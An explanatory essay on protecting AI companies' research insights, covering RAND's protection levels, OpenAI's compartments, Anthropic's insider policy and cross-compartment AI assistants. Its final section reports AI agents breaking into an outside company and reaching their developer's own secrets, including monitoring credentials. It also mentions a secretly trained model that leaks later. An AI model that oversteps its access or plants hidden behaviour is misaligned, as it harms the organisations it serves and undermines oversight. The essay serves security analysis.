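In May 2025, RAND held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists, half of whom contributed remotely in their own time. The specialists judged whether attackers with various resources could carry out each kind of attack, and how well different defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned the yes-or-no answers into scores and compared the two sets of judgements to find defences that looked too weak or stronger than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature.

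They identified 44 ways of stealing insights, 38 of which came from the framework for weights. Five of the six additions rely on what a person can see, hear or remember: former employees, friendly conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over a researcher's shoulder. These would be of little use to someone trying to steal a terabyte of weights. The sixth is a model that someone has secretly trained to pass on secrets later.

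The specialists worried most about staff being recruited or manipulated. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit an exposed password, a badly configured system or a talkative former employee. A company that hasn't dealt with these weaknesses therefore has little reason to start with soundproof rooms.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then defined five levels of protection, each matched to an attacker and each including the measures of the levels below it.

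| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | How the company divides its insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with several days and $1,000 | No compartments, only basic computer security |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, which managers apply |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists and monitored transfers |
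| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | Separate encryption keys and two-person approval |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The claims are more tentative for the higher levels. Level 4 would "likely" stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies, while level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of their top-priority operations.

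Level 5 would also forbid remote work on insights, restrict travel and perhaps require staff to live on site. Wartime Los Alamos had similar restrictions, but its scientists could talk freely inside. Level 5 would combine that isolation with the internal divisions of the Manhattan Project's plants. Its most sensitive compartments could share no staff, which would make it hard to accommodate the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit.

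### One request at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company, FrontierOrg. Its training team has found a recipe for reaching a given performance with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr Chen, who works on the data team, has to decide which data to prioritise next, so she needs to know how the amount of computing power the recipe saves depends on the data.

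If the company has no restrictions, Chen asks a colleague for the recipe over a chat service. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. Nobody can later work out how many copies exist.

At level 1, the company has secure logins and encrypted, logged communications. Chen opens the training team's files and reads the full recipe. Any other employee, or a thief with one employee's login, could do the same.

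At level 2, she can't open those files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. No system checks what the summary contains, so the company relies on the team head's judgement.

At level 3, the training team's compartment has the codeword ALPINE and Chen's has SUMMIT. The owner of ALPINE has to authorise the request. An ALPINE researcher then writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before.

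At level 4, two people from ALPINE have to approve the request. The summary carries a hidden mark that identifies Chen's copy, and the restrictions on where she can send it also apply to any document she bases on it. A thief who controlled every SUMMIT server still could not read ALPINE's files, because they have separate encryption keys.

At level 5, Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who may not see technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people together deliver it on a storage device at an agreed place.

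Chen receives much the same summary at level 2 and above, but the higher levels make it harder for a dishonest colleague, or someone who has broken into her team, to get anything more. Level 2 therefore looks like the best trade-off in this example, because it takes the recipe away from most of the company and adds only a few messages. Level 3 is worth the extra effort if the company fears a team head who shares too much or an insider who collects a little from every team.

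The scenario ends when the summary arrives, but a researcher would probably have more questions. Suppose Chen needs five exchanges before she can decide. She finishes within a week if each takes a day, but needs ten weeks if each takes two weeks. These times are invented, but the number of exchanges matters because whoever writes the summary does not know which details will be important to her. Chen might also know something about the data that would change the recipe. At level 5, there may be nobody who could notice this, as with the scattered facts in Stasser and Titus's experiment.

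### Where the experts disagreed

The specialists agreed that insights need to be compartmentalised, that staff are one of the main risks and that levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. They disagreed about expensive physical protection, such as soundproof rooms and buildings that block radio signals. Some people from traditional cybersecurity doubted it was necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought it essential against foreign states. The two groups may have had different attackers in mind.

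Measures that would reduce productivity were highly controversial. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that security was necessary and that strict security would have significant drawbacks, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified those drawbacks for a particular organisation.

The workshop could not settle this. RAND lists only one of the 20 participants under AI research and one under AI safety, so the people who would have to work under these rules were barely represented. The levels are also expert judgements, and nobody measured how many thefts each level prevents or how much research it delays. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level or say which insights deserve protection. They leave companies to weigh the value of each insight against the disruption caused by protecting it.

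### OpenAI's tents

The best public account of compartments at an AI developer is a July 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed people close to OpenAI. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese* (2025), the company was developing projects under a system called tenting, in which only people who had been read into a project could see its code and data or join discussions about it. OpenAI had also introduced fingerprint scans for sensitive areas and disconnected some of its systems from outside networks.

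OpenAI developed o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024 under the codename Strawberry, using a "tent", a group of staff cleared to know about the project. Only they could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. This kept the details from other employees, but anyone who noticed colleagues falling silent could tell they were hiding something.

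Staff complained that the tents slowed development and made it harder to work with other teams. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Compartments this large are inefficient even as security, because someone who needs a single fact must either go without it or learn the whole secret. The same person said that more people were later told what they needed to know without being told other things. This suggests that OpenAI moved towards smaller compartments, although a few anonymous comments are not enough to establish how much the tents had delayed work or how much time the change saved.

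OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 but moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI's "tents", which limit information about a project to approved staff, could not have prevented distillation, because it requires only the answers that OpenAI gave its customers. The tents could still protect o1's training methods, which those answers did not fully reveal.

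### Which insiders does Anthropic's standard cover?

In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give its staff different levels of clearance and to set permissions for each role. It said these would cover training techniques, the settings of training runs and other sensitive data. The plan was not binding, though many of its measures were already in place.

Anthropic's formal commitments concentrated on protecting model weights. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to use as its models become more dangerous. One set, ASL-3, is mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the security part of ASL-3 is meant to stop people from obtaining the weights illicitly. A company could therefore meet this standard even if a training recipe circulated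 widely among its staff.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to cover. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. All other insiders were classed as "basic" and remained covered.

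These labels depend on a person's access rather than their skill. An engineer of ordinary ability who can request access counts as sophisticated, while a highly skilled thief who cannot request it counts as basic, unless a state has recruited them. Someone in a position like Linwei Ding's at Google might have fallen outside the standard because of his job alone. The policy gives no figure for how many employees have such access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exception covers a handful of people or much of the technical staff.

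Anthropic called the revision minor, but put ASL-3 into effect later the same month, which makes it look as if the company lowered the requirement in order to meet it. These insiders would still face controls, since the 2024 plan required employees to have a stated reason and a colleague's approval to get temporary access to the weights. The policy also promised further protection at higher levels. But Anthropic no longer promised that ASL-3 would make the weights highly secure against the people best placed to steal them. RAND's level 3, despite the matching number, is stricter about insiders, because it is meant to stop even those as senior as a leading member of the research team.

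Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. The company now publishes risk reports on its models and a roadmap of safety goals. One goal was to start ambitious research projects aimed at "unprecedented levels of security", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. By April, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, though this does not yet show whether they will work. Later that month, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

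Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections on redactions and on outside reviewers' access. This division is sensible because a detailed public account of who can access the model weights would help a thief. But it leaves the public dependent on the reviewers to check whether the access lists are short enough.

In April 2026, reports described unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic had not released to the public. People can use a model without access to its weights, so limiting weight access to a few staff does not prevent this kind of breach. A developer also needs a list of who may use each unreleased model, and if partners run the model on their own systems, the list has to be enforced there too.

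### How long do the secrets last?

A developer only has to restrict access to a secret until it loses its value, and in AI this may happen quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months.

Short-lived secrets are easier to keep. At the invented laboratory's leak rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people leaks a secret is 28% over four months, compared with 99.3% over five years. With 50 people, the four-month risk is 1.7%. A leak halfway through the four months also gives a rival a head start of only two months.

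An AI company's secret methods are worth less the sooner its rivals are likely to match them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods are four months ahead needs about 29% less computing power than its rivals for the same result, and one whose methods are two years ahead needs about 88% less. A company might therefore reasonably protect an unusual discovery much more strictly than an improvement that others are likely to find within months.

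Releasing a product can change how long the secrets behind it last, as OpenAI's reasoning model shows. Buck and Anders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (May 2026) that OpenAI kept the model secret for ten months. An earlier version already existed in November 2023, and the secrecy lasted until September 2024. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. If so, OpenAI kept its secret better than it realised, but the story is hearsay and does not establish that limiting which staff knew was the reason.

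Buck also estimates how much employees in general learn before outsiders do. He doesn't work at an AI company, but he often talks to people who do. He guesses that the private information he would get from a job at one would be about as useful as learning now what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. Company staff he asked gave similar answers, but nobody has surveyed them properly. He was judging how useful the information would be for making AI go well, so his figure is a poor guide to what a competitor would pay for it.

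Buck thinks the most useful inside knowledge concerns safety, such as how companies shape a model's character and what problems they run into, and that knowledge of new algorithms is the least useful. Some of the secrecy that protects a company's commercial lead therefore also keeps outside safety researchers from the information they most want. He also thinks a technical employee learns more than half of what the company's chief executive knows and Buck does not. If so, these companies do compartmentalise knowledge, but fairly loosely.

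The four-month gap alone is not enough to tell whether stricter compartments would help. Buck and Anders suspect that companies have few important secrets, since open-weight developers stay close behind with less computing power and worse data. But companies may instead have many secrets and leak them. Open-weight developers have probably also relied heavily on distillation, in which case their methods are further behind than their models' performance suggests. Stricter compartments would widen the gap only to the extent that leaks keep it small.

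In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, although probably only dozens needed the details of any given breakthrough. He expected a few American companies to pull far ahead within a couple of years unless their secrets leaked. The small gap in 2026 is equally consistent with his fear of leaks and with Buck's view that there was little to leak.

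Aschenbrenner thought that companies should accept a 10% slowdown in return for security, because progress at 90% of the usual speed is better than losing the entire lead to theft. Whether he is right depends on how rivals make progress. Suppose a company is four months ahead and its restrictions slow it by 10%. If its rivals can only copy what it does, they slow down too and remain behind. If they have enough ideas of their own to keep up the company's original pace, they catch up after 40 months, or after about 13 months if the restrictions slow the company by 30%.

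He also pointed out that a company bears the whole burden of being slowed down by security, while its country shares the benefit. A company might therefore choose less security than would be best for the country, even if it judged its own interests correctly.

Secrets could become more valuable again. Buck and Anders expect that, for now, competition will keep pushing companies to release models quickly. But if one company used AI to speed up its own research and pulled clearly ahead, it would have less reason to release its best models. Four months of secret progress might then include discoveries that would once have taken years.

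### AI assistants that reach every compartment

An AI assistant that can read all of a company's code has a cross-compartment role, and any employee can ask it for help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant could reveal one team's methods to someone who isn't allowed to open that team's files. For example, it could use ALPINE's recipe to answer Dr Chen's question without ALPINE's permission.

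How a company can stop its AI assistant from revealing restricted information to staff depends on how the assistant got that information. If it looks up files when someone asks a question, the company can limit its search to files that person may read. If the files were part of its training data, there is no separate file to block. The assistant might complete a programmer's line of code with a technique from another compartment, and the programmer might not realise it was secret. She would have no reason to report it, and the logs would contain only her request for help with her own work.

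If 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day and one answer in 10,000 mistakenly reveals something restricted, the company has two such disclosures every day. Most might be trivial, but an insider could collect them over time without making the requests to other teams that a company at RAND's level 3 would notice.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, from level 2 upwards, companies review any plan to train a model on sensitive insights and use the resulting model only within the same security boundary. At level 4, they also recommend banning coding assistants that run on another company's servers. This keeps secrets from leaving the company, but an internal assistant can still reveal one team's secrets to another. A separate assistant for each compartment would be safer but less useful.

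AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, may gain access that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During the attack they also breached OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Filtering an assistant's answers does not protect against this. Developers have to treat each agent as an insider, limit its access to what its current task requires, and monitor it with systems it cannot reach.
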